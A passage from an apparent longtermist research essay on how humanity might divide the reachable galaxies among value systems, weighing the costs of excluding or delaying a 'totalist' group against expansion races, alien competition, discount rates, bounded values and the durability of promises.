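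Anyone who plans to exclude the totalists faces a practical worry, which is that they might secretly launch probes of their own. A 5-kilogram antimatter probe at 99% of light speed has about $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ joules of kinetic energy, less than the world now uses in two days. Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 probes to each galaxy so that one survives the dust, which would take about two months of the world's energy use per galaxy. Making the antimatter and hiding the launch would be much harder than finding the energy, but a totalist group that knew it would otherwise get nothing would have a strong reason to try.

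### What a race selects for

The others may not get what they want from the race either. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks what kind of settlers would be at the front of a long-running expansion in which nobody enforces property rights in empty territory.

In his model, a probe, which he calls a seed, lands at an "oasis" such as a star. The colony there grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. Let $R$ be the resources it has built up, $C$ the price of one seed, and $A$ the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. The number of survivors is

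$$G = \frac{R}{C \times A}.$$

If $G$ is greater than 1 at the front, a colony can launch slightly sooner, or send its seeds slightly further, and still replace itself. Its descendants then pull ahead of everyone else's. This continues until $G$ falls to 1, when the leading colonies are using all their growth for speed. An oasis may then launch a huge number of seeds, but on average only one survives to found a new colony.

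Tougher seeds are extremely valuable in such a race. If a trillion ordinary seeds must leave for one to arrive, a million seeds that penetrate twice as far would be enough, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far.

A colony that stops to create happy minds launches later, and its descendants fall behind the front. The same happens to a colony that stops for art, worship or wild ecosystems. The totalists would face this problem even if the others admitted them from the start. They therefore lose less by being excluded from such a race than from a peaceful division, because the race uses up much of what they would have won.

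Latecomers may also find something left, since Hanson suggests that a region the wave has already passed could contain large amounts of unused resources. In his model, some oases stay empty because many seeds die on the way and because colonists ignore places where growth is too slow. The totalists might find such places good enough, since a site where growth is too slow to win a race can still support many people.

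*Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) also finds that expansion favours exploitative strategies. In its simulations, even slow interstellar travel roughly doubles the peak number of parasitic civilisations.

But selection needs many generations, and Sandberg notes that there would be only a few if probes flew straight from home to each galaxy. Even selected settlers might not burn everything. If a launch needs only hours of a star's output, a group can launch first and spend the remaining billions of years on whatever it cares about.

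*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) objects on biological grounds that very fast reproduction can be maladaptive. Animal species generally don't maximise reproduction, and the number of human births peaked in 2012. The objection seems more convincing for the settled interior of an expansion than for the front, where the population is extremely sparse. According to the life history theory the paper relies on, dense populations and strong competition favour slower reproduction, while sparse populations and plentiful resources favour faster reproduction.

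In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. That coordination probably has to come before anyone leaves. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list reply to Wei Dai, Hanson (1998) explains that property rights would slow an expansion if they had any effect at all. Anyone who broke the rules could then get ahead, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

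### Why a first claim might last

Sandberg assumes that the totalists couldn't take any galaxies by force. A civilisation that can turn matter into energy can destroy its own resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would use up a great deal and gain nothing. This doesn't deter an invader who only wants to stop the occupants from using the galaxy. *Against the Empire* (2008) questions whether expansion is worthwhile even where nobody is in the way, and says the resources needed rise astronomically when the settlers have to conquer occupied sites.

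Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) calls such a situation defence-dominant, because whoever gets a star system first can keep it indefinitely. The first owner would be whoever is most powerful when settlement begins if the rule is "finders keepers", or whoever is richest if systems are auctioned. Later owners might sell or give away some systems, but Forethought expects the final division to depend heavily on the initial one.

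The essay also describes how a temporary exclusion could become permanent before any ship leaves. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seven such periods add up to 1,270 years, which covers the totalists' whole wait. The people who excluded them would have had centuries to ensure that the exclusion was upheld when it was due to be reconsidered.

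Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how an early lead could grow. Once AI systems can do all the work, output can pay for more workers, who produce more output. Growth then speeds up as an economy gets larger. The essay illustrates this with the equation

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ is a constant. If two countries start at 60 and 40 and don't trade, the smaller one has reached only 100 by the time the larger one reaches 600. The leader's part of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%.

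The main objection is that technology spreads. A country that is behind can copy what the leader had to invent, and Forethought doubts that a leader could prevent this without a very large and coordinated effort. Copying might let the totalists catch up on Earth, but in space it would only give them the same probes as everyone else, after others had already settled all the galaxies they could reach.

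That is why seizing the solar system matters so much in Forethought's argument. A country that briefly produced 90% of the world's output would normally lose its lead once the others caught up, but not if it had taken 90% of the solar system in the meantime. The essay leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system, or only about 60%.

Commenters on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* disagree about how much of an advantage expanding into space would give. One thinks that whoever starts to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun has a good chance of gaining a decisive advantage, unless advanced AI has already determined the winner. Another asks whether settling the solar system creates any first-mover advantage beyond the ordinary economic benefits of a large lead. If the winner emerges on Earth, the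 totalists need to be part of the political settlement there, and a right to launch probes later would be worth little.

### Whether the law would protect a latecomer

The Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. On a plain reading, no state could own a galaxy just because its probe got there first.

This would help the totalists less than it seems to. The treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, but it doesn't clearly say who owns the material they extract. A 2015 United States law lets American citizens own what they extract. The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, say that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. A replicator that took an entire planet apart to build computers could count as a mining operation.

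The treaty also promises all states free access to celestial bodies. Totalists who arrived second could cite this promise, but the treaty has no procedure for making the occupants share. Any party can also withdraw with a year's notice, so a state could give notice while it was still building its collectors.

80,000 Hours suggests that agreement on better rules might be most feasible for questions that aren't urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system. However, of the 400 to 500 people working on space governance, it counted fewer than five researching it with the very long term in mind. Forethought has proposed delaying widespread settlement and resource extraction to keep options open. The nightwatchmen it proposed in 2026 would also need agreement before launch.

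### Redistribution and trade

After admitting the totalists, the others could also share what they had already taken. They could do this at any time for galaxies they could still contact, but the totalists would have no way to insist on it.

In a comment on LessWrong, Jordan Stone describes a similar problem between two superpowers, only one of which can reach other stars. The weaker one could threaten nuclear war unless it received half the galaxy. But the war would destroy it too, so Stone doubts anyone would believe the threat. The totalists are weaker still, since they may not have a state or any weapons.

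A treaty enforced by AI could replace the threat. Forethought imagines two countries that agree to align all their military and police systems with a treaty, and check each other's systems. Neither could then break the treaty, even if its leaders changed their minds. If such a treaty required the others to hand over galaxies later, it would in effect give the totalists the reserved share they lack in this case. The totalists would need to be strong enough, or have strong enough allies, to secure the treaty before launch.

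Trade needs less goodwill, but the totalists would have little to sell. By year 1,000 they might own some land and machines in the solar system, which settlers in a distant galaxy couldn't use. Only information could reach the settlers fast enough to serve as payment, and they would have plenty of their own. The totalists would do better to buy galaxies before launch, while people at home still want money or political support. Galaxies might be cheap then, because most people have no plans for them.

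### Competition from aliens

Everything so far assumes that the rivals start from Earth. Alien civilisations might also want the galaxies, but a head start is worth much less to a rival that starts far away.

Suppose our descendants and an alien civilisation expand at the same speed $v$ from places a distance $L$ apart. They meet halfway after $t$ years. If our side leaves $T$ years late, the aliens advance by $vT$ in the meantime, and the two sides then divide the remaining $L - vT$ equally. Our territory ends $vT/2$ short of where it would have ended. Since its radius would have been $vt$, it loses a fraction $T/2t$ of its radius and, if the same happens in every direction, about

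$$\frac{3T}{2t}$$

of its volume. If the fronts would have met after a billion years, each year of delay loses 1.5 parts in a billion. That is about eight times the loss to the horizon, but still tiny.

The table uses the average galaxy density from Ord's figures, assumes expansion at nearly the speed of light, and leaves out the stretching of space during the journey.

| Years of expansion before the fronts meet | Galaxies settled from Earth | Fraction lost in a 1,000-year wait | Fraction lost in a million-year wait |
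|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 31,000 | 1 in 130,000 | 0.75% |
| 1 billion | 3.9 million | 1 in 670,000 | 0.15% |
| 2 billion | 31 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.075% |

In the middle row, the totalists' tenth would be 390,000 galaxies, and they would lose less than one of them if everyone waited 1,000 years. The presence of aliens would reduce their share far more, because without aliens they could have expected nearly 2 billion galaxies. The totalists would lose nothing to the horizon, since nobody from Earth would get near it.

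Here too, speed matters more than avoiding delay. Olson's earlier paper *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) compares civilisations that expand at 50% of light speed and take 10 million years to make full use of a place with others that expand at 52% and take 100 million years. The first kind controls more of the universe early on, but the second overtakes it. If the expansion of space is ignored, the overtaking formula gives a crossover distance of about 1.2 billion light years.

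### How far away the aliens might be

Hanson, Martin, McCarter and Paulson (2021) give the best-known estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They assume that evolution must complete several very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation. If there are $n$ steps, the chance of completing them all grows with the $n$th power of the time available. Most civilisations should therefore appear far in the future, on planets that last much longer than Earth, which makes humanity look strangely early.

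Their explanation is that "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly and stop others from arising in their territory, will soon fill the universe, and civilisations like ours can only appear before that happens. Hanson and his co-authors estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each grabby civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

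The argument weakens if evolution needs fewer unlikely steps and the longest-lived planets can't support advanced life. Most of those planets orbit red dwarfs, and nobody knows how habitable such planets are. If civilisations arise only around stars like the Sun, humanity isn't very early, and its timing needs much less explanation.

The estimate also has to account for the fact that we see no aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a civilisation which set out 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of 2.6 million galaxies. No civilisation seems to have done so. Hanson and his co-authors reply that grabby civilisations expand so fast that their light arrives only shortly before they do. That is possible, but it means the lack of visible aliens can't easily count against the theory.

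Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, use a similar model of expansion but don't estimate when civilisations would meet. They are far less certain about how often civilisations arise, and start by treating every order of magnitude from $10^{10}$ to $10^{-100}$ civilisations at our stage per cubic billion light years per billion years as equally plausible.

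The affectable universe has a volume of about 19,000 cubic billion light years. If expanding civilisations appeared at a rate of 0.001 per cubic billion light years per billion years, there would be about 19 new ones every billion years. At a rate of 0.000001, there would be one about every 50 billion years, and our descendants might never meet another civilisation, in which case the horizon would limit how far they could expand.

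Olson and Ord narrow this range with the self-indication assumption, under which we reason as if we were randomly chosen from all possible observers, and so favour theories on which many observers are in our situation. In their model, the unoccupied fraction of space is $e^{-x}$, where $x$ grows with the rate at which expanding civilisations appear and with the cube of their speed. After they apply the assumption, the probability density of $x$ is also proportional to $e^{-x}$, so the unoccupied fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with an average of one half.

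This is close to Hanson's 40% to 50%. But both results depend on treating humanity as a typical example of some group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Olson and Ord acknowledge reasons to be sceptical of the self-indication assumption.

The assumption also makes low expansion speeds much more probable, because slow expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours. Someone who began undecided between top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed would end up 99.9% confident in the lower one. Olson and Ord say that if future engineers find fast probes practical, something in their cosmology or their use of the assumption must be wrong. Slow probes would make everyone's territory much smaller, but they wouldn't increase the fraction lost to a delay, because the speed cancels out of $3T/2t$.

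Galaxies that go to aliens may still have value. Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out. For totalists, any happy aliens would offset some of the loss.

On these figures, aliens give the others only a poor argument for leaving immediately without the totalists. Even if alien fronts were only 200 million years away, everyone would lose less than one part in 100,000 by waiting 1,000 years together, while the totalists could lose everything if the others left without them.

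## Value systems that are impatient, easily satisfied or very patient

Even if nobody touches a group's share while it waits, the loss depends on what the group wanted the share for. The totalists think a happy life is equally good whenever somebody lives it, so they lose only the one part in 5.5 billion that passes beyond the reachable horizon each year, plus some starlight that goes unused. Some other groups could lose most of what they care about in a century, while others could wait a billion years and lose nothing.

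### Groups that discount the future

Some people care less about a good thing the later it happens, even if they are certain that it will happen. This attitude is called pure time preference. If each year of delay takes a fraction $\delta$ off the value of a good, a share that arrives $D$ years late loses

$$1-(1-\delta)^D$$

of its value. At 1% a year, a century's delay loses 63%. Over the same century, the horizon takes about two parts in 100 million.

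| Yearly discount | Loss from a 100-year wait | Loss from a 1,000-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | all but 1 part in 17 trillion |
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| none (horizon loss only) | 1 in 55 million | 1 in 5.5 million |

The higher rates aren't unusual. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses 1.5% as a low rate and 3% as a medium one. A group might also value a promised share less because it doubts the promise will be kept, but that is a risk of permanent loss, and including it in the discount rate as well would count it twice.

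A group with a 1% rate has little use for distant galaxies in the first place. Suppose its settlers spread at nearly the speed of light through evenly scattered stars. The number of stars they hold grows with the cube of the time $t$ since they left, so the discounted value of what they do in year $t$ is proportional to

$$t^3 e^{-0.01t}.$$

For the impatient value system, the value gained each year peaks after 300 years, and about 99% of the total comes within the first 1,000. Everything more than 1,000 light years away is therefore worth at most about 1% of the total to it. If it had to wait 1,000 years for a tenth of the universe, it would lose almost all the value of that share, but the other value systems could prevent nearly all of that loss by giving it a tenth of the nearby stars now.

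Sandberg and colleagues suspect that very impatient groups wouldn't play much part in settling space, because they would never start projects that take so long. They also describe how people who exist as software, or who can hibernate, could make waiting easier by suspending themselves until their share arrives. This would help people who mind the experience of waiting, since 1,000 years would seem to pass in an instant, but not people who discount the future by calendar time.

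Patient groups have their own reason to worry about an impatient one that receives its share early. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, lists the wrong discount rate among the mistakes that could lose most of the future's value. Suppose, adapting his example, that people in 2100 can gain one unit of value next year by giving up half a unit every year from 2300 onwards, for a million years. With a 2% discount, all those later losses add up to only 0.44 units, so the trade looks good. Without a discount, they add up to about 500,000. (MacAskill starts the losses in 2250, but at 2% they would then total 1.2 units and a discounter would turn the trade down.)

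### Groups that care about people now alive

Another kind of urgency comes from what philosophers call a "person-affecting" view. On this view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, so a happy life that never begins isn't a loss. Bostrom (2003) asks what a person-affecting utilitarian, who cares mainly about people who exist or will exist, should think about delay.

If nobody alive today will live long enough to use the stars, the unused starlight doesn't harm any of them. Extinction would still take about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people alive when Bostrom wrote, but he puts this loss in the same broad range as poverty and disease. The conclusion changes if some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from space settlement. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary medical breakthroughs below 1%.

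How much is at stake then depends on how much one person can benefit from enormous resources. Bill Gates doesn't seem vastly happier than people with far less money, which suggests that extra resources soon stop helping much. But Bostrom points out that future technology might turn matter into longer lives and greater mental powers, and it isn't clear that those benefits would stop growing with more resources. If they don't, even a 1% chance of them is worth an astronomical amount to people, but only if they are still alive to receive them. Someone with this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed.

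The loss from delay is therefore the number of people who die while waiting. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute, gives a world death rate of 7.7 per 1,000 people and a population of 8.3 billion, or about 64 million deaths a year. This yearly loss of 0.77% is about 42 million times the horizon loss.

Even this rate is too low for a long wait. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) explains that the crude death rate isn't adjusted for how old a population is. The world's rate stays fairly low partly because babies keep joining the population, but nobody new can join the people alive today. At a constant 0.77% a year, 46% of them would survive a century, but hardly any will unless medicine changes a great deal. A group that cares only about people now alive would lose almost its entire share in 100 years, and certainly in 1,000.

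Bostrom's 2026 paper deals with a different delay, that of superintelligent AI, but it works out in detail what waiting costs living people. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, which he models as a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. If superintelligence went well, it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability $x$ that it kills everybody, raises life expectancy compared with never launching it if

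$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below 97%. If the technology would only raise the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the danger over time, the best delay is usually under ten years, though it can be much longer if the danger is very high and falls slowly. He favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most with the real system to study.

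In his 2003 calculation for total utilitarians, if the chance of survival is about half, one extra percentage point is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years. For people now alive, it is worth a delay of at most about ten months. Going from 50% to 51% raises the chance of success by a fiftieth, and at a death rate of 2.5% a year, a fiftieth of them die in that time.

In Bostrom's model, a higher discount rate can favour waiting longer, because the extra centuries of life lie mostly in the far future while the danger of a failed launch is immediate. If life after the launch would also be much better than life now, a higher rate favours launching sooner, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

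In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a participant who is apparently Bostrom writes that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, but thinks it may deserve a voice in a "moral parliament", where several moral views each have some say.

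The model's results for falling death rates are the most useful part for a group waiting for its share of space. In Bostrom's example, a 90% drop in age-related decline would make a 50-year wait about as dangerous as a wait of less than ten years is today. A group that the others exclude from the galaxies could still have access to medicine. If its members had the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, about half of them would still be alive after 1,000 years.

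### Groups that are easily satisfied

A group can also be indifferent to delay because it doesn't need much. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines a value function as bounded if no possible world can exceed some fixed amount of positive value, and unbounded otherwise. Under a linear value function, which is unbounded, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value, but under a bounded one with a low enough limit, it might achieve nearly all of it.

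A simple example of a bounded function is

$$V = \frac{n}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of galaxies that a group controls. One galaxy gives half of the maximum value and 99 galaxies give 99%. A group with these values and a tenth of the universe would lose a little over 300 galaxies to the horizon in 1,000 years, like the totalists, but this would lower $V$ by only about one part in $10^{16}$.

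A group that wants just one galaxy, and doesn't mind which, loses nothing to the horizon for about 150 billion years, because until then it can still reach a galaxy outside the Local Group. If the other groups let it have one inside the Local Group, the horizon never affects it. If it wanted to live by the light of Sun-like stars, it would have to get its galaxy much sooner, but a delay of 1,000 or even a million years would make almost no difference.

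A group is easily satisfied only if it places a low limit on the value of the difference that humanity itself makes. Some people might instead think that there is a limit to how good the universe as a whole can be. Forethought points out that the universe is probably vast and full of other civilisations, so nothing humanity does can change its total value by much. Over such a small range, any smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so this second group values each galaxy about as much as the last and loses about the same fraction from a delay as the totalists do.

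Even then, it may not be satisfied with what its neighbours do. Forethought distinguishes two ways of combining good and bad things:

- **Together.** The group subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the limit to the result. A large surplus of good things can make up for some suffering elsewhere.
- **Separately.** The group applies a limit to the good things and another to the bad things, and then adds the two results. Once the good things are close to their limit, more of them can't compensate for anything.

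Suppose that on the second view a single star system of flourishing people would achieve more than half of the possible good. If good and bad count symmetrically, a single star system of misery would produce more than half of the possible bad. In a fully settled universe, that much misery takes only about one part in $10^{22}$ of the resources. A group with this view can therefore wait almost indefinitely for its own galaxy, but it still has to care who settles the others in the meantime.

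Forethought considers the first view less plausible because it implies that tiny changes to a future can hugely change its value. If a million galaxies of good things exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad ones, adding one utopian star system could turn a worthless future into a mostly great one. This is a serious objection to the view as a theory of what is good, but it doesn't matter much for estimating a group's loss, because people can hold implausible values and still lose or gain by the standards of those values.

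The main danger for an easily satisfied group is that it ends up with nothing. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilisations with bounded aims might stay at home and wait, but warn that this is risky if expansionist ones are around. In principle, the other parties would give up little to protect such a group, since a single galaxy is one part in 17.5 billion of what they have to divide.

Superlinear values are at the other extreme, where twice the resources are more than twice as good. If value grows with the square of the number of galaxies, each year of waiting loses two parts in 5.5 billion instead of one, which is still tiny. But if every additional galaxy doubled the total value, losing 3 galaxies in a year would destroy seven eighths of that value. MacAskill regards superlinear values as very implausible, partly because their holders would accept a high risk of extinction for a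 chance to settle space slightly faster.

### Groups that would wait anyway

A very patient group might not want to use its share for billions of years. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

where $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At today's background temperature of about 3 kelvin, this is roughly $3 \times 10^{-23}$ joules. A computer can avoid most erasures by working in steps that it can later reverse, but it still has to correct errors, and each correction erases something.

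Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković's aestivation hypothesis is that advanced aliens may be sleeping until the universe is cold enough to compute using little energy. (Aestivation is the summer equivalent of hibernation.) They estimate that waiting until the universe reaches its final temperature would multiply the computation a given amount of energy can power by $10^{30}$. At that rate, the mass of the Earth alone could power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

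The practical gain is probably much smaller. They calculate that below about $10^{-8}$ kelvin, which the universe will reach in around 270 billion years, quantum effects limit how small and light the parts of a memory can be. A joule would then erase about 300 million times as many bits as it does now, which is still enough to make waiting worthwhile. By their figures, probes travelling at 99% of light speed could reach about 70,000 times as much matter as one supercluster contains, so a group that saved a single supercluster until then would do thousands of times more computing than one that used all the reachable matter today.

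If this is right, a group that wants as much computation as possible loses no computing time by receiving its share in year 1,000, because it would have left its computers off anyway. It still loses a few galaxies to the horizon. It also can't ignore the division of space, because it plans to secure its raw materials before it sleeps, and somebody has to hold them for hundreds of billions of years.

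Bennett and colleagues, who object that today's hot and cold matter can power erasures just as well without a wait, agree that the calculation changes once all the matter within reach has settled at one temperature. Suppose a civilisation then has a warm store of matter at temperature $T_R$ under a colder sky at temperature $T$. The number of bits it can erase is proportional to

$$\frac{T_R}{T} - 1 - \ln\frac{T_R}{T}.$$

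If a value system waits to run its engine until the sky is 100 times colder than the store, it gets about 94 units of erasure. If it runs the engine once when the sky is ten times colder and again at 100 times colder, it gets only 6.7 units each time. Running the engine more often yields even less.

Bennett and colleagues think even this reason to wait need not apply yet. A civilisation could seal some background radiation in an insulated box today and more in another box when the sky is colder. Heat flowing between the boxes would power erasures, and no disorder would escape to the sky. The civilisation could keep doing this until it had used all the matter within reach to build boxes. The cooling sky is therefore an extra reason to control as much matter as possible, including dead matter. The same reasoning applies to any project that consumes order, such as galaxy-scale art.

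Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised his argument fairly, though this doesn't mean he accepted their criticism. In 2025, MacAskill described the details as disputed. Even if the criticism is right, patience may help in a different way, because computers waste less energy when they run slowly. Bennett and colleagues note that doubling the time a step takes halves the disorder created by driving it forward. A group that planned to run its computers slowly for a trillion years would lose very little by starting 1,000 years late.

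### Which groups could accept a 1,000-year wait

Totalists lose little by waiting if their share is safe, and so does a group that wants a lot of computation eventually. A group that wants one galaxy can also accept a delay, as long as someone leaves a galaxy unclaimed. Groups with a 1% annual discount rate would lose almost a tenth of their share's value in ten years, and those who care only about people now alive would lose nearly everything within a lifetime.

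Many real groups have mixed values, and a little impatience can account for almost all of what they lose from delay. Suppose 99% of what a group hopes to gain is on totalist terms and 1% is benefits to people now alive. If all those people die during the wait, the group loses 1% of the value of its share, which is 55,000 times what it loses to the horizon in 1,000 years. The other groups could prevent most of this loss by sharing their medicine, without giving up any galaxies.

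Groups that expect exclusion also have a reason to exaggerate their impatience, since impatience is a good argument for letting them in now. The others could test the claim by offering a choice between a small share today and the full share in year 1,000. A group that really discounted at 1% a year would accept a share 23,000 times smaller to avoid the wait. The totalists would refuse that offer if they trusted the others to hand over the full share later.

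## Weighing a postponed share against a share wrongly granted

Admitting the totalists today is also risky, so the others need to weigh that risk against the losses from delay. If totalism is as bad as its opponents fear, a tenth of the universe will fill up with lives that make it worse. It may be impossible to take that tenth back, because the first division of star systems could last indefinitely if they are easy to defend. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* also argues this.

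Published work covers parts of this choice. Ord weighs delay against small improvements in how a civilisation settles space. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* considers how long deliberate changes to the world are likely to last. Tomasik argues for dividing the universe before anyone leaves, and Forethought examines how one set of values could stay in power permanently. Searches found no published statement of the whole argument, so the comparison below is new. The probabilities in its examples are invented.

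### A formula for linear values

The comparison uses six quantities:

- $q$ is the probability that the value system deserves its share.
- $V$ is the value of the share if the system deserves it.
- $H$ is the harm the system would do with the share if it doesn't.
- $f$ is the fraction of the share that the horizon takes during the wait.
- $r$ is the permanent-loss risk, which includes the chance that the others wrongly refuse a deserving system at the end.
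- $a$ is the chance that the wait exposes an abhorrent system before the others admit it.

Admitting the system today has an expected value of $qV - (1-q)H$. If the others wait and then admit it unless they have found it to be abhorrent, the expected value is about

$$qV(1-f-r) - (1-q)(1-a)H.$$

Postponing therefore costs $qV(f+r)$ and saves $(1-q)Ha$, so it is the better choice when

$$(1-q)Ha > qV(f+r).$$

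Suppose the others are 90% confident that the totalists deserve their share, and think that granting it wrongly would do as much harm as granting it rightly would do good. Then $q$ is 0.9 and $H$ equals $V$. Over 1,000 years $f$ is one part in 5.5 million, which is negligible if $r$ is 1%. Postponing then loses about $0.009V$ of expected value and avoids $0.1aV$ of expected harm, so it is better if $a$ is more than about 9%.

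If $r$ is 20%, postponing loses $0.18V$. It could prevent a loss of at most $0.1V$, even if the wait were certain to expose an abhorrent system, so postponing is worse whatever $a$ is. With these values of $q$ and $H$, the same is true whenever $r$ is above about 11%.

(The formula leaves out one small benefit of a broken promise, which is that it would keep out an abhorrent system too. Including this lowers the 9% to about 8%. Adding unused starlight could raise $f$ to slightly over one part in a million, which makes no visible difference. Impatient groups would need a much larger $f$, and the formula doesn't suit groups that are easily satisfied.)

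This is a calculation for people who are unsure about totalism. Committed totalists would set $q$ to 1, and for them postponing saves nothing.

### How much harm a mistake would do

The assumption that $H$ equals $V$ needs checking, because the totalists want to create minds that are only barely happy. If each mind has welfare $w$, totalism values it at $w$. A critical-level view with a threshold of $c$ values it at $w - c$. If both views measure welfare on the same scale, then

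$$\frac{H}{V} = \frac{c-w}{w}.$$

The harm $H$ equals the value $V$ when the threshold is twice each mind's welfare, and is five times $V$ when the threshold is six times that welfare. The harm shrinks as the minds get happier, so the totalists could make their admission much less risky by promising to create fewer, happier people.

The table shows how high $a$ has to be for postponing to win.

| Confidence that the system deserves its share | Harm if it doesn't | Needed $a$ if $r$ is 1% | Needed $a$ if $r$ is 20% |
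|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | equal to $V$ | 1.5% | 30% |
| 90% | a fifth of $V$ | 45% | postponing can't win |
| 90% | equal to $V$ | 9% | postponing can't win |
| 90% | five times $V$ | 1.8% | 36% |
| 99% | equal to $V$ | 99% | postponing can't win |

If the harm is more than nine times $V$, admitting the system today is worse than never admitting it, even at 90% confidence. Postponing still makes sense, because the others can refuse when the wait ends if they have learned nothing reassuring.

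$H$ could be large for some systems. Forethought points out that on many moral views bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, and that some bad things may take fewer resources to produce. A group that extorts resources through threats could do harm far beyond its own tenth, and Forethought adds that people who refuse to make threats could lose most of their resources to it. The totalists seem less dangerous than such a group, unless they are also willing to make threats.

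### Permanent loss against the horizon

A 1% risk of permanent loss is as bad as about 55 million years of horizon loss, since 1% of 5.5 billion is 55 million. In the running example, the totalists lose a little over 300 galaxies to the horizon in 1,000 years. A 1% chance of losing their whole share is an expected loss of 17.5 million galaxies, or 55,000 times as many.

The horizon would matter more than the reliability of the promise only if the yearly chance of permanent loss were below one in 5.5 billion. An arrangement that reliable would last 5.5 billion years on average, about a billion years longer than the Earth has existed. The others would also have to be almost certain of its reliability. If they thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the promise was worthless, their expected loss from that alone would be more than five times the horizon loss over 1,000 years.

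The kinds of delay therefore differ mainly in $r$. If rivals settle everything and reserve nothing, $r$ is close to 1. If everyone waits, nobody occupies the galaxies, and the main danger is that the wait never ends or that the totalists don't get a fair hearing. If the others hold the share in trust, $f$ can fall almost to zero, but $r$ may rise because the trustees might disobey.

Only the risk that comes from the delay belongs in $r$. Humanity might go extinct in the next 1,000 years whether or not the totalists have a share. Early admission would reduce this risk if it got people into space sooner, but Tarsney notes that settling space clearly protects against asteroids and supervolcanoes and protects much less against artificial superintelligence, engineered pathogens or nuclear war. Most of $r$ therefore probably comes from politics.

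### How long a promise might last

Tarsney models a deliberate change to the world as lasting until a "nullifying event", after which it no longer matters whether anyone made the change. His main example is an effort to prevent human extinction. A later catastrophe could nullify the effort by wiping out the civilisation it saved. The evolution of another intelligent species could also nullify it, because that species would have built a civilisation even if humans had died out.

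If nullifying events happen at a constant yearly rate $\nu$, a change survives for $T$ years with probability $e^{-\nu T}$. Applied to a promised share, this gives

$$r = 1 - e^{-\nu T}.$$

Tarsney is reasonably confident that the rate in his example is below one in 100 a year. He sees no clear reason to rule out rates as low as $10^{-20}$. The table applies rates from this range to a 1,000-year promise, again with 90% confidence and $H$ equal to $V$.

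| Yearly chance of permanent loss | $r$ over 1,000 years | Needed $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.99% | postponing can't win |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | postponing can't win |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 in 5.5 million | 1 in 300,000 |
| $10^{-20}$ | practically zero | 1 in 600,000 |

The answer depends almost entirely on the promise's yearly failure rate, which nobody can estimate to within several orders of magnitude. Picking a rate from the middle of the range doesn't help, because the high rates dominate the average. Suppose the others are 99% sure that their promise is perfectly safe, but think there is a 1% chance that it has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing each year. Then $r$ averages 0.63%, and $a$ has to be above 5.7%.

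A promise to the totalists is probably more fragile than Tarsney's example. A civilisation usually ends only through an enormous disaster, but a government could quickly cancel the promise and carry on as before. Tarsney also finds few cases in history of people correctly predicting the effects of their actions even centuries ahead.

A broken promise, however, is a permanent loss only if it stays broken. Tarsney similarly argues that an attempt to change the world permanently matters only if the world would otherwise have stayed as it was. If one government cancelled the share and another restored it 200 years later, before anyone had settled the galaxies, the totalists would have lost very little.

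Advanced AI could make a promise much more durable. Forethought describes how a ruling power could build an AI system whose goal is to enforce a constitution. The power would keep copies of the system in several places so that no single accident could destroy them all. It could also reload the original version from time to time and ask it whether the AI systems now in charge still interpreted the constitution correctly. A clause granting the totalists their tenth in year 1,000 could survive this way long after everyone had forgotten its purpose.

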